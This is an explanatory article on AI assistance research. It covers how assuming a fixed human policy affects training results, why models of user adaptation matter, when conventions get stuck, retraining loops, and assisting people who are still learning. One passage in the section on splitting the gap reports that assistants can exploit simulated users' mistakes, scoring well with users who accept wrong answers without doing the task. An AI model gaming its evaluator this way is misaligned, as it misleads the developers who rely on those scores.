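# Fixed human models in AI assistance: how people adapt to an assistant, and whether training results carry over to real users

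## What does it mean to assume a fixed human policy?

Many AI assistants learn by trial and error in simulation, where a program called a human model takes the user's place. The human model may place blocks, press keys or write messages (a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation is called a simulated user), and the assistant learns which of its own actions help. Much of this work assumes a fixed human policy, meaning that the human model's rule for choosing actions stays the same whatever the assistant learns to do. Real people differ from the model from the start, and their behaviour changes further as they work with the assistant. An assistant that did well in training may therefore do worse with real users, or at least behave differently.

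### A house with a hidden plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a builder make a house out of blocks in the video game Minecraft. Both can place and break blocks, but only the builder can see the plan. The world is small, at 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant can do some tasks with hardly any knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation once the builder has outlined it. To help with final decorations, it needs specific information that it can get only by watching the builder.

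The state s is the arrangement of the blocks and the players, and θ is the goal, here the plan. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores the human's action aᴴ and the assistant's action aᴿ. A block that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1 point, and a block that takes it further away loses 1 point. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The builder's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), depends on the plan. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), cannot depend on the plan, so it depends on the history h of all states and actions so far, which contains the clues to the plan.

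Both players receive the same reward. An assistance game is a two-player game of this kind, in which person and assistant share one reward but only the person knows the goal. The joint return measures how well a pair of policies does:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of one episode, such as one house. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. E is the average over starting positions, plans and the chance element in both players' choices. A best response to a human policy is the assistant policy that earns the most with it:

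BR(πᴴ) = the πᴿ that maximises J(πᴴ, πᴿ)

The joint return depends on both the human's policy and the assistant's. To find the assistant's best response, we fix the human's policy and search only over the assistant's.

### From two players to one

Once πᴴ is given, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which one agent acts step by step without seeing the whole state. This reduction treats everything about the person as part of the agent's environment.

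Start with the goal. The state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ, and θ stays the same until the episode ends. Then come the person's actions. In the game, the next state s′ depends on both players, through a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). But the human policy supplies the probability of every human action, so one can average over them:

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summing over aᴴ

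The human action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The calculation treats a builder laying a brick like a change in the weather, as an event that happens with some probability after the assistant acts. The reward is averaged over the human's actions in the same way.

At each step, the assistant observes the new arrangement of blocks and the action the person took, which is evidence about their plan. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's new belief in a plan θ is proportional to its old belief times πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). For example, there might be two equally likely plans, a flat roof and a pitched roof. A builder with the pitched-roof plan would place a certain corner block now with probability 0.6, and a builder with the flat-roof plan would do so with probability 0.2. If the builder places the block, belief in the pitched roof rises from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

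So the assistant uses the human policy both to predict what the person will do next and to interpret what the person does. If real builders place that corner block equally often under both plans, placing it is not evidence for either plan, and the assistant is wrong to become more confident.

### Where the framework came from

The construction goes back to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), in which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues at Oregon State University defined what they called the assistant POMDP. The assistant acts until it chooses to do nothing, and then the person moves. The human policy is part of the transition function, which simulates one action by the person whenever the assistant chooses to do nothing. In this first study of the framework, twelve participants tried the resulting assistants in two simple computer games, one about walking through doors and one about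 cooking. The experimenters assigned the goals because, in earlier informal trials, people who chose their own had changed them halfway through, which the model did not allow.

A companion paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance - Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006), set out several of the framework's assumptions and described the user as "oblivious of the assistant". *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) restated the framework more cleanly as a hidden-goal Markov decision process (MDP). This can be thought of as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP whose transitions already include the person's response.

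Fern and Tadepalli also proved that hiding only the goal makes the problem no easier in the worst case. Finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even if the world itself contains no randomness, so no efficient general solution is known. This is because one can move the randomness of any POMDP into the person. Formally, then, the person and the environment are interchangeable.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) combined this work in a journal article with the same title as the 2006 paper. In the door game, their assistants saved participants just over half of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. A crude human model can evidently be good enough when the task is simple and the user knows how to do it.

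The next step was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which made the human a second player who also chooses a policy. Long-term AI safety was part of the background. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's look back at the period, describes a naive plan then under discussion, which was to infer human values from a huge record of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise them. The 2016 paper addressed some of the problems with that plan by putting the human and the machine in the same world at the same time.

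Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the hidden-goal process differs from a special case of their game only in treating the human as part of the environment rather than as a second player. A second player has a reason to teach the robot, for example by giving up some reward now to make the goal clearer. They proved that in some games, once the robot has learned its best response to a person who acts as if alone, that person does better by acting differently. This undermines the fixed-policy assumption, because the robot's best response to a human policy can give the human a reason to abandon that policy.

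Their paper also reduces its game to a POMDP, but this reduction differs from the one described above because neither player's policy is fixed. An imaginary coordinator chooses for both players, and at every step it gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible goal. With five human actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ such rules to choose from, nearly ten million, whereas with a fixed human policy the only choices are the assistant's own actions. The coordinator must also be able to program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

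*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) shows, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, that once the human policy in an assistance game is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. The human, who was treated as a player in the 2016 formulation, can then be treated as part of the environment when computing an assistant. The Minecraft work uses this method by choosing a human model, holding it fixed, and solving the resulting POMDP.

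Not all current work assumes a fixed human policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and compares their total reward with what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. This benchmark does not hold the human's policy fixed.

### What "fixed" can mean

Someone who calls the human policy fixed may mean that it ignores history, that it does not change while the assistant trains, or that real users will follow the same policy in deployment. Any of these can hold without the others.

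Under a memoryless policy, a person's actions depend only on the current state and the goal, not on what happened earlier. Fern and colleagues assumed this in 2014 but noted that their framework did not require it. Laidlaw and colleagues assume it in their definitions for simplicity, citing a proof that at least one optimal human policy is memoryless. That proof doesn't cover how real people behave, and when Laidlaw and colleagues fitted models to recordings of real people, a model with memory predicted their actions better than one without.

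A memoryless policy can still react to what the assistant does. In the door game, the state includes which door is open, so a person can walk through a door because the assistant opened it without remembering anything. Fern and colleagues saw some participants keep to one path whatever the assistant opened, while others were more flexible. A memoryless policy can describe both kinds of participant.

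Whether the policy changes during training depends only on the software. If the programmers stop updating the human model before the assistant starts to learn, the policy is fixed. Fern and colleagues' assistant instead estimated the user's policy. It started from a guess, which they got by solving the task without the assistant and assuming that people favour the better actions. After each episode in the door game, it revised the guess by counting what the user had done. This count gives an action from the first episode the same weight as one from the hundredth, which is sensible if the user has a constant policy that the assistant does not yet know, but much less so if the user is changing.

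Assuming that the human policy stays the same in deployment means assuming that the real user follows πᴴ and keeps following it after an hour, or a month, with the finished assistant. This is a claim about people, and no programmer can make it true. Whether training results carry over depends mainly on this assumption.

A fixed human policy can still react to how the assistant has behaved in the past if it is history-dependent, written πᴴ(aᴴ | h, θ). Suppose a builder keeps building, but stops to knock down the wrong blocks whenever the helper places two in a row. The builder will stop often with a clumsy helper and never with a good one, while following the same rule. The problem still reduces to a POMDP if we add to the state whatever the person keeps in mind, here the number of wrong blocks in a row, and specify how it changes from step to step.

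A fixed policy can include learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that helps a human who does not yet know which options are rewarding and learns by trying them. The human's hundredth choice may be quite different from the first, but the rule for learning from rewards stays the same.

Any adaptation that is a reaction to past events can be described as a fixed policy on a long enough history, which could make the assumption empty. It is therefore more useful to ask which reactions a human model contains. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on recordings of people who built either alone or with an experienced human player. None of those recordings shows anyone responding to the AI assistant, which had not yet been trained. The model still gives probabilities for what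 a person does next with that assistant, but they are extrapolations. A model whose memory covers a single building session also cannot represent a habit that forms over weeks.

### Why researchers fix it anyway

Much of the appeal of assuming a fixed human policy is computational. In general, planning jointly for two players who know different things is NEXP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time solution exists. Assistance games are easier than that worst case, but still hard. Even updating an estimate of the user takes time. Fern and colleagues tested two versions of their door assistant, one that always planned with a default user policy and one that planned with the updated estimate. The default version took about 0.002 seconds per action and saved users 51%, while the updated version took 0.056 seconds and saved them 55%. Both savings figures had margins of about five points,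 and the versions also differed in how they valued actions, so the small gap is weak evidence about the value of updating. In the cooking game, which had about 140,000 states, updating after each episode was not practical, so both versions kept the default.

A frozen model also gives the learning algorithm a stable target. Training compares how much reward different assistant actions bring. If the human model changes between comparisons, the same action brings a different reward, and nobody can tell whether a better score came from the assistant or the human model. Training is difficult even with a frozen human model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing alongside one. They attributed this to noise in the shared reward, which depends on the human model's actions as well as the assistant's.

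Researchers also use fixed human models because they have few people to study. The Minecraft human models were based on recordings of 18 episodes from five participants. One of the models, made by behaviour cloning (training a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation), then generated 10,000 episodes for a rival assistant to learn from. Fern and colleagues limited the number of trials per participant to avoid tiring people. When they wanted to test deeper planning, they cited the cost and effort of user studies and instead simulated users with policies learned from the earlier participants. Deeper planning did better, saving up to 62% of actions compared with 54%. They said this was unsurprising because the planner used the same policy that drove the simulated users.

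Safety is another reason to train with a simulated human, although not in tasks that only involve doors and blocks. An assistant that learns by trial and error makes mistakes early in training, and if it is steering a powered wheelchair, those mistakes could injure a real passenger.

### Where the assumption goes unstated

Some work relies on a fixed human policy without presenting it as an assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from observed behaviour, is an old example. Its standard methods assume the person performs the task optimally or nearly optimally, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the classic method is a best response to that human policy.

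*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, also assumes a fixed human policy, though less obviously. Its assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. Empowerment is roughly the number of distinguishable future states the person could reach, and the theory is that someone with more options can get to whichever goal they have. The assumption enters through the environment in which the assistant learns. Because the agent does not know the human policy, the paper uses the environment's transition function to capture the changes that human actions cause. This is the averaging step from the POMDP reduction, with the human policy left implicit. A single transition function P describes the environment only if that policy stays fixed, because P changes when the person's habits change. The user study trained the assistant with real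 people on a spacecraft-landing game that most players find very hard, so participants had ample opportunity to improve while the formalism assumed a fixed policy.

The results of their other experiment also depend on how the simulated person behaves. That person moves greedily towards a goal on a grid while the assistant shifts heavy blocks. An assistant that tries to infer the goal sometimes puts a block on top of it. The simulated person then waits beside the block, giving no further clue, until the trial runs out of time. With the person boxed in at the centre of the grid and every space a possible goal, goal inference succeeded in 50% of trials and empowerment in 100%. Du and colleagues read this as a weakness of goal inference, and it is, but it is also partly a result of using a human policy with no rule for being stuck. A real person might step back or circle the block, which would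 give the assistant more evidence about the goal.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment over the behaviour that a person's current policy produces, and argues against counting every future the person could conceivably reach. The assistant's objective therefore depends on what the person does now, and it changes if the person takes up new habits because of the help.

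## What is lost when the person changes?

Better data can correct a human model that was wrong from the start. But even a perfect model of today's users wouldn't include how people change after they get the assistant.

### Splitting the gap

Let m be the human model and R the finished assistant. Let h₀ be the policy a person follows before meeting R, and h₁ the policy they have settled into after adapting to it. With J as the joint return:

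J(m, R) − J(h₁, R) = [J(m, R) − J(h₀, R)] + [J(h₀, R) − J(h₁, R)]

The left-hand side is the gap between training and real use. The first bracket is the model error, and the second is the adaptation effect. The equation always holds because J(h₀, R) is added once and subtracted once. A positive bracket means real use is worse than expected, and a negative one means it is better.

The two parts can also cancel out. If an assistant scores 100 in training, 80 with newcomers and 100 with experienced users, the total gap is zero. The training score was 20 points too high for newcomers, and people then improved by the same amount. A developer who checked only the total gap would think the human model was accurate.

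Some of the Minecraft human models built faster than real people, and others built more slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that after ten minutes of building alone, real participants had finished 80% of a house, compared with at least 99% for models trained purely to earn reward and between 30% and 41% for models trained by behaviour cloning. Simulations with reward-trained partners will therefore tend to overstate what the team can do, while those with behaviour-cloned partners will tend to understate it.

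Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved an upper limit on model error in conversations. Let δᵢ measure how far the simulated user's probabilities for the next message are from the real user's at turn i, on average over real conversations. For a conversation of H turns, with no reward larger than R_max in size:

|J(real user) − J(simulated user)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summing over i from 0 to H − 1

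An error in the first turn counts H times because it can change every later turn, while an error in the last turn counts once. If δ is the same in every turn, the sum is δ · H(H + 1)/2, which is 55δ for ten turns and 210δ for twenty. This is a worst case, and many conversations will recover from an odd reply. The theorem also assumes that the real user follows one fixed rule. If that user is a newcomer, the theorem bounds only the first bracket. Applying it to an experienced user would bound the whole gap, but then nobody could measure δ until people had adapted.

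Training tends to make an assistant score higher with the human model than with real users, because it favors whatever behavior scores highest with the model, including exploiting the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users made by prompting a language model often accepted wrong answers or revealed the right one, so an assistant can score well with them without doing the task.

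The adaptation effect is harder to measure because J(h₀, R) describes someone who has the assistant but still acts as they did before. Real people may start to change within minutes, so a first session only approximates this case.

Even when people have not changed, their behaviour can depend on the assistant in ways the human model leaves out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a prompt for an image generator. The simulated users had different levels of patience, which limited how many questions they would answer. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, participants decided when to stop. With the trained assistant, they matched a reference image better and needed fewer questions. The length of the exchange therefore depended on the assistant, which a patience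 level chosen in advance does not capture. The participants' policies need not have changed, since a person who stops once they are satisfied is following a single rule that depends on the history of the exchange.

Adaptation can also do harm. Suppose a hypothetical assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong. A careful new user catches 80 of the wrong ones and misses 20, or 2% of all suggestions. After months of mostly good suggestions, the same person checks less, catching only 30 and missing 70, or 7%. Even a human model that copied the new user perfectly would understate these later misses by a factor of 3.5.

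Making the assistant more accurate may not solve this if its good record leads people to check its work less. With a user who catches only 30% of errors, the assistant's own error rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2.9% to beat the original result with the careful user. Studies of over-reliance have tried to measure how much less real users check.

### A better convention that the assistant never tries

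In that example, the person would have done better not to change. The opposite loss occurs when the assistant never gives the person a reason to change.

A convention is one of several ways two partners could coordinate, and it works only if both follow it. Suppose convention X scores 6 points a round, convention Y scores 10, and a mismatch scores 0. The person starts on X. If the person will always follow X, the assistant's best response is also X, which scores 120 points over 20 rounds, while insisting on Y would score 0.

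Now suppose that after each mismatch the person switches to Y with probability p, and then stays there. (This probability is the person's adaptability, the central quantity in what roboticists call the bounded-memory adaptation model.) The person is still on X in round t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these up gives the expected number of mismatches, so insisting on Y for N rounds earns on average:

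10 · [N − (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p]

With p = 0.3, the pair can expect about 3.3 mismatches in 20 rounds, and insisting on Y is worth about 167 points. With p = 0.05, the pair can expect almost 13 mismatches, and insisting is worth only about 72 points. The break-even value of p is about 0.11. Over 100 rounds it falls to about 0.022, because there are more rounds to make up for the early mismatches.

| Assistant's policy | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
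|---|---|---|
| Follow X | 120 | 600 |
| Insist on Y, p = 0.02 | 34 | 566 |
| Insist on Y, p = 0.05 | 72 | 801 |
| Insist on Y, p = 0.1 | 112 | 900 |
| Insist on Y, p = 0.3 | 167 | 967 |

The right policy depends on how readily the person switches and how long the two will work together. A human model that always follows X sets p to zero, whatever its real value.

The split of the gap doesn't reveal this loss. An assistant that follows X earns 120 with the model and 120 with a newcomer. It earns 120 again in a later set of 20 rounds, because the person has never met a mismatch and so has never changed. Both brackets are therefore zero. The training score matched real use exactly, but with p = 0.3 the pair earned 47 points less than it could have. Comparing training with real use shows how accurate the simulation was for one assistant, but not whether a different assistant would have been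 better. Here, the simulation would have given the better assistant a score of zero.

### Why retraining may not help

A developer could train an assistant, let people adapt to it, fit a new human model to their behaviour, and train again. If people adapt optimally, this process is a series of alternating best responses, in which each side in turn chooses its best policy given the other's current one.

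Some evidence suggests that people adapt this way in simple tasks. In the three experiments of *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), people's actions were consistent with the calculated optimum for each policy the machine followed. The experimenters prescribed what counted as a good outcome, so the optimum was much easier to define than it is in everyday work.

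Because the reward is shared, no step of this procedure can lower the pair's payoff, but the procedure can stop before it reaches the best pair of policies. If the person follows X, the assistant's best response is X, and the person's best response is then to keep following X. Both would gain by moving to Y together, but whoever moved alone would cause a mismatch. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) points out that when all players share one payoff, the best joint strategy is always an equilibrium, but a local search may end at a worse one.

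A small difference in the first set of recordings can settle which convention everyone ends up with. Suppose a developer trains one assistant for a group in which some users follow Y and the rest follow X. Y is the better choice for the assistant only if more than 37.5% of users follow it, since 10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625. If 30% do, the assistant follows X, which gives the users on Y a reason to switch. At 40%, the assistant follows Y and the pressure to switch falls on the users on X. The next round of recordings will then seem to confirm the choice.

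All-or-nothing payoffs are part of the reason players can get stuck at a worse outcome. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) describes a game in which the best outcome is for both players to choose 0. If one player starts at 4, best responses lead to 4 and −4 and stay there. In the family of games the paper studies, the procedure reaches the best equilibrium when the shared benefit varies smoothly with the players' choices.

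In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop for tools that people trust with whole decisions. A designer builds a general tool, sees where people use it, and optimises it for those cases. People then decide again where to use it. For example, if people use a flight-booking agent only for personal trips, the designer stops optimising it for business travel. Each step improves the combined results of person and tool or leaves them the same, and the loop eventually settles.

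In one worked example, people find the general tool useful for only one of four kinds of case. The loop extends its usefulness to two kinds and then stops. The best possible tool would serve only one kind, which the loop never reaches, and would take nearly the opposite actions. In simulations with 1,000 random tasks per setting, the loop found the best tool between 26% and 86% of the time. It did worst when people could distinguish many kinds of case and the tool could distinguish only a few. However, the tools it settled on were often nearly as good as the best one. The simulated users always handed over a decision when the tool did better on average, which real people do not reliably do.

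Repeated retraining can also make a model worse if the developer trains on people's decisions without knowing which ones were right. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, consider a company that trains each version of a model to copy decisions people made with the previous version's help. The next version is better or worse than the last depending on whether people improved on the advice or made it worse. Quality can level off wherever people do neither, and there may be several such points, some with poor decisions.

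In an experiment by Sühr and colleagues, 1,408 participants chose from 18 items to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Some received advice from one of six models, whose own solutions reached between 72% and 92% of the maximum value. Participants reached 89.4% with the worst model's advice and 92.6% with the best, compared with 90.9% without any. Because they improved greatly on bad advice and barely on the best, the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92%. This estimate is encouraging, but the study measured only single steps of the retraining loop. The models had learned from optimal solutions rather than from earlier participants' answers, and nobody retrained them between groups.

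For some tasks, a single round of best responses is enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) begins with a robot that is a best response to a person who acts as if alone. In the paper's example, the two are building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape could take it at the side or on top. The person places it at the side. Someone building the other shape would do the same half the time, so a robot whose belief in the right shape was 0.25 raises it only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. It then builds the wrong shape, and the person could not have stopped it.

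A person who anticipates how the robot will interpret each move acts differently. If they wanted the other shape, they would have a reason to put the block on top, where it could not be misread. A robot designed to account for this can treat a block at the side as a clear sign of the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this one extra round of reasoning reaches an optimal pair of policies in tasks where a single action can distinguish all the goals. That solves a problem of interpretation, whereas in the example with X and Y, both players already know what they want but neither gains by moving first.

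### What is possible when both sides learn

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human acts on their current preference and the assistant responds to that action. Each round's shared reward lies between 0 and 1.

Success is measured by assistance regret, which is a factor α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus what the two players actually earned. Because the players are compared with the best pair, a poor convention counts as a loss. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

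The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Players stuck on a convention worth 6 when 10 is possible earn 60%, just short of the guarantee. If that convention were worth 6.5, they could stay on it forever and still meet the guarantee.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher factor unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. For example, a person might have 100 possible requests but only five signals. The assistant can give one response to each signal, so it needs five responses that together satisfy as many requests as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. The problem remains hard even if one planner controls both players, and the number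 of policy pairs to search grows exponentially with the size of the game.

The algorithms get around the size of this search by using diminishing returns: each response added to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already large. That leaves the problem of coordination, since the two players learn separately. The proof imagines a central planner who picks a pair of policies in every round. The human follows the human half of the plan, while the assistant has to learn its half from rewards. Apart from a small term for unlucky runs, the regret is then at most the sum of two parts:

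- the planner's shortfall against the best pair;
- the assistant's shortfall against the planner's choices for it, which grows with the number of times the planner switches.

Between switches, the human's policy stays the same, so the assistant is again learning to respond to a fixed human. Each switch makes part of what it has learned outdated. The human's policy should therefore switch rarely, and the assistant should notice changes quickly.

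This split also explains how fast the regret grows. The planner switches about √T times over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. An assistant that must follow S switches has a shortfall of about √(T · S), which is T^(3/4) when S is √T. The players therefore need 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall per round.

A shared code lowers the rate to T^(1/2), so halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. Before play, the human and assistant agree on a random string of human actions that means "new policy". At each switch, the human plays this string and then uses further actions to spell out what the assistant should do from now on. If each has ten available actions and play lasts a million rounds, the signal takes 12 rounds and the message takes 10, and the human's actions in those 22 rounds serve only to communicate.

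These rates describe very long interactions. With ten actions on each side, the main term of the T^(3/4) bound is 100 · T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and setting the unknown constant to 1. The bound gives no useful guarantee until this term falls below T, which takes 100 million rounds. By the same rough calculation, the bound for the version with a shared code falls below T after about 40,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

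The larger obstacle is that the result assumes the human runs a prescribed algorithm. In every round, the human must compute the planner's joint policy from all past preferences and then follow the human half of it. This calculation ignores what the assistant has done, so the human changes policy, but never because the assistant was helpful, clumsy or hard to predict. Those reactions make up the adaptation effect. The theorem shows what two cooperating learners could achieve, but it gives no guarantee for an assistant paired with a person who adapts in their own way.

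It also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Preferences may vary from round to round, but not in response to what the players do, which rules out an assistant that changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that some such restriction is necessary. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the players' past behaviour, then in some games no learning algorithm would ever match the best pair. In one such game, with three preferences and two signals, the players would average at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best pair, however long they played.

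## What if the person is learning or teaching while being helped?

In the examples so far, the person has known the goal and acted on it, perhaps with some mistakes. An assistant can then infer that the person probably wants what they often choose. That inference can fail if the person is still finding out what they like, or if they know the assistant is watching and act partly to inform it.

### A person who is still finding out

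Someone who has just moved their desk to the window may like it there, or may only be trying it out. In 2019, Chan and colleagues turned this difficulty into a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options called arms, after the levers on slot machines. Each arm has its own average payout, and the player can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Regret is what the player loses by not always pulling the best arm:

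regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μₜ)

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μₜ is the average payout of the arm the player pulls in round t.

In the assisted version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The person sees the resulting reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study assistants that also see the reward in each round.

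If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often, and its expected regret will stay below a fixed limit however long they play. But the regret of a player who has to learn must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Suppose the person is a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far. One arm is safe and gives a known reward of 0.5 every time. The other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. If the better arm happens to give nothing at first, the person switches to the safe one. Once the robot pulls the safe arm too, neither of them learns anything more about the better one. The person keeps suggesting the safe arm, and each suggestion raises the robot's count for it. The pair then loses 0.3 per round on average, forever.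 Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can get stuck like this, so a robot that ignores the person's learning may never find the best arm.

The same learner would do well with a robot that sometimes pulls arms the person didn't suggest. The robot sets aside some rounds for each arm, makes these rounds rarer over time, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. Every arm gets enough pulls for the person's averages to become accurate, while the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks to zero. The person doesn't need to explore, as long as they suggest the arm with the best average so far more often than any other.

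### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Chan and colleagues simulated five ways of learning:

- **Epsilon-greedy** picks the arm with the best average so far, except that 10% of the time it picks at random.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift** repeats an arm that has just paid and otherwise moves to another at random.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each arm, draws one value from each range, and picks the arm with the highest draw.
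- **Upper credible limit (UCL)** favours arms whose payout rate could plausibly be high, with some randomness. Researchers have used it to model human behaviour.
- **The Gittins index** scores each arm by its expected payout and by the value of what another pull might teach. It is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. They abandon even the best arm whenever it gives no reward, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But if every reward is 0 or 1, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from the person's next suggestion, because they suggest the arm the robot just pulled after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. The robot can therefore run the best available bandit algorithm as if it observed the rewards itself, and no human-robot pair can do better.

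Thompson sampling does much better alone in the long run, but its suggestions are harder to interpret. A change of arm may mean that the last pull gave no reward, or only that the random draws came out differently.

To keep its probability of picking a wrong arm at or below f, a robot choosing among N arms needs suggestions that carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For four arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, the pair tended to have lower regret when a strategy's first five suggestions carried more information, with a correlation of −0.82.

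### What it cost to ignore learning

Each simulated game had four arms and 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues trained one assistant for each kind of learner and another for a person who already knows the best arm but sometimes picks a different one by mistake. They then tested every assistant with every kind of person. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for epsilon-greedy | Assistant that assumes the person already knows |
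|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| UCL | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored learning was worse than no help for every learner except UCL. With the right model, the assistant helped every learner except the Gittins learner, which was already close to optimal and did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training. The win-stay-lose-shift learner, with its own assistant, finished with a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

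An assistant with a wrong model of learning was usually better than one with no model of learning. In 16 of the 20 pairings of a learner with an assistant trained for a different learner, the learner did better than with the assistant that ignored learning. However, only 9 of the 20 did better than with no help, and the epsilon-greedy learner lost reward with every assistant except the one trained for it. An assistant therefore needs a roughly correct model of how people learn, not just the knowledge that they do.

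Chan and colleagues checked what a robot would infer from a learner's first five choices if it assumed the person already knew the best arm. For three of the five learners, those choices made the robot's estimate of the payout rates worse than its starting guess.

In another version, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. Assistants trained with learners first pulled various arms to help the person learn about them, then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the person had come to favour. The assistant trained with someone who already knew the arms skipped the first stage.

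No people took part in these experiments. People can learn quickly in such tasks. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports that 60 participants choosing between two options started at chance and picked the better one about 85% of the time by the tenth trial. But they had no assistant, and it's unclear how they would have learned if a robot had kept overruling them.

### Later work on people who learn

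Recommender systems face a similar problem. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) study a system that repeatedly offers two items and records only which one the user takes, in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. They point out that a learning user's mistakes are systematic, not random. Someone who wrongly expects to dislike documentaries never picks one, so they never discover that they would like them, and the system records only more rejections.

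Their algorithm's regret grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is larger for users who learn more slowly. When γ is close to zero, halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds. At γ = 0.4 it takes about a thousand times as many, and at γ = 0.5 the average is no longer guaranteed to fall. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) had already found that learning from such a user's accept-or-reject decisions is inherently harder than the standard problem of finding the best arm.

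The question is still partly open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches a learner and tries to infer the reward. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

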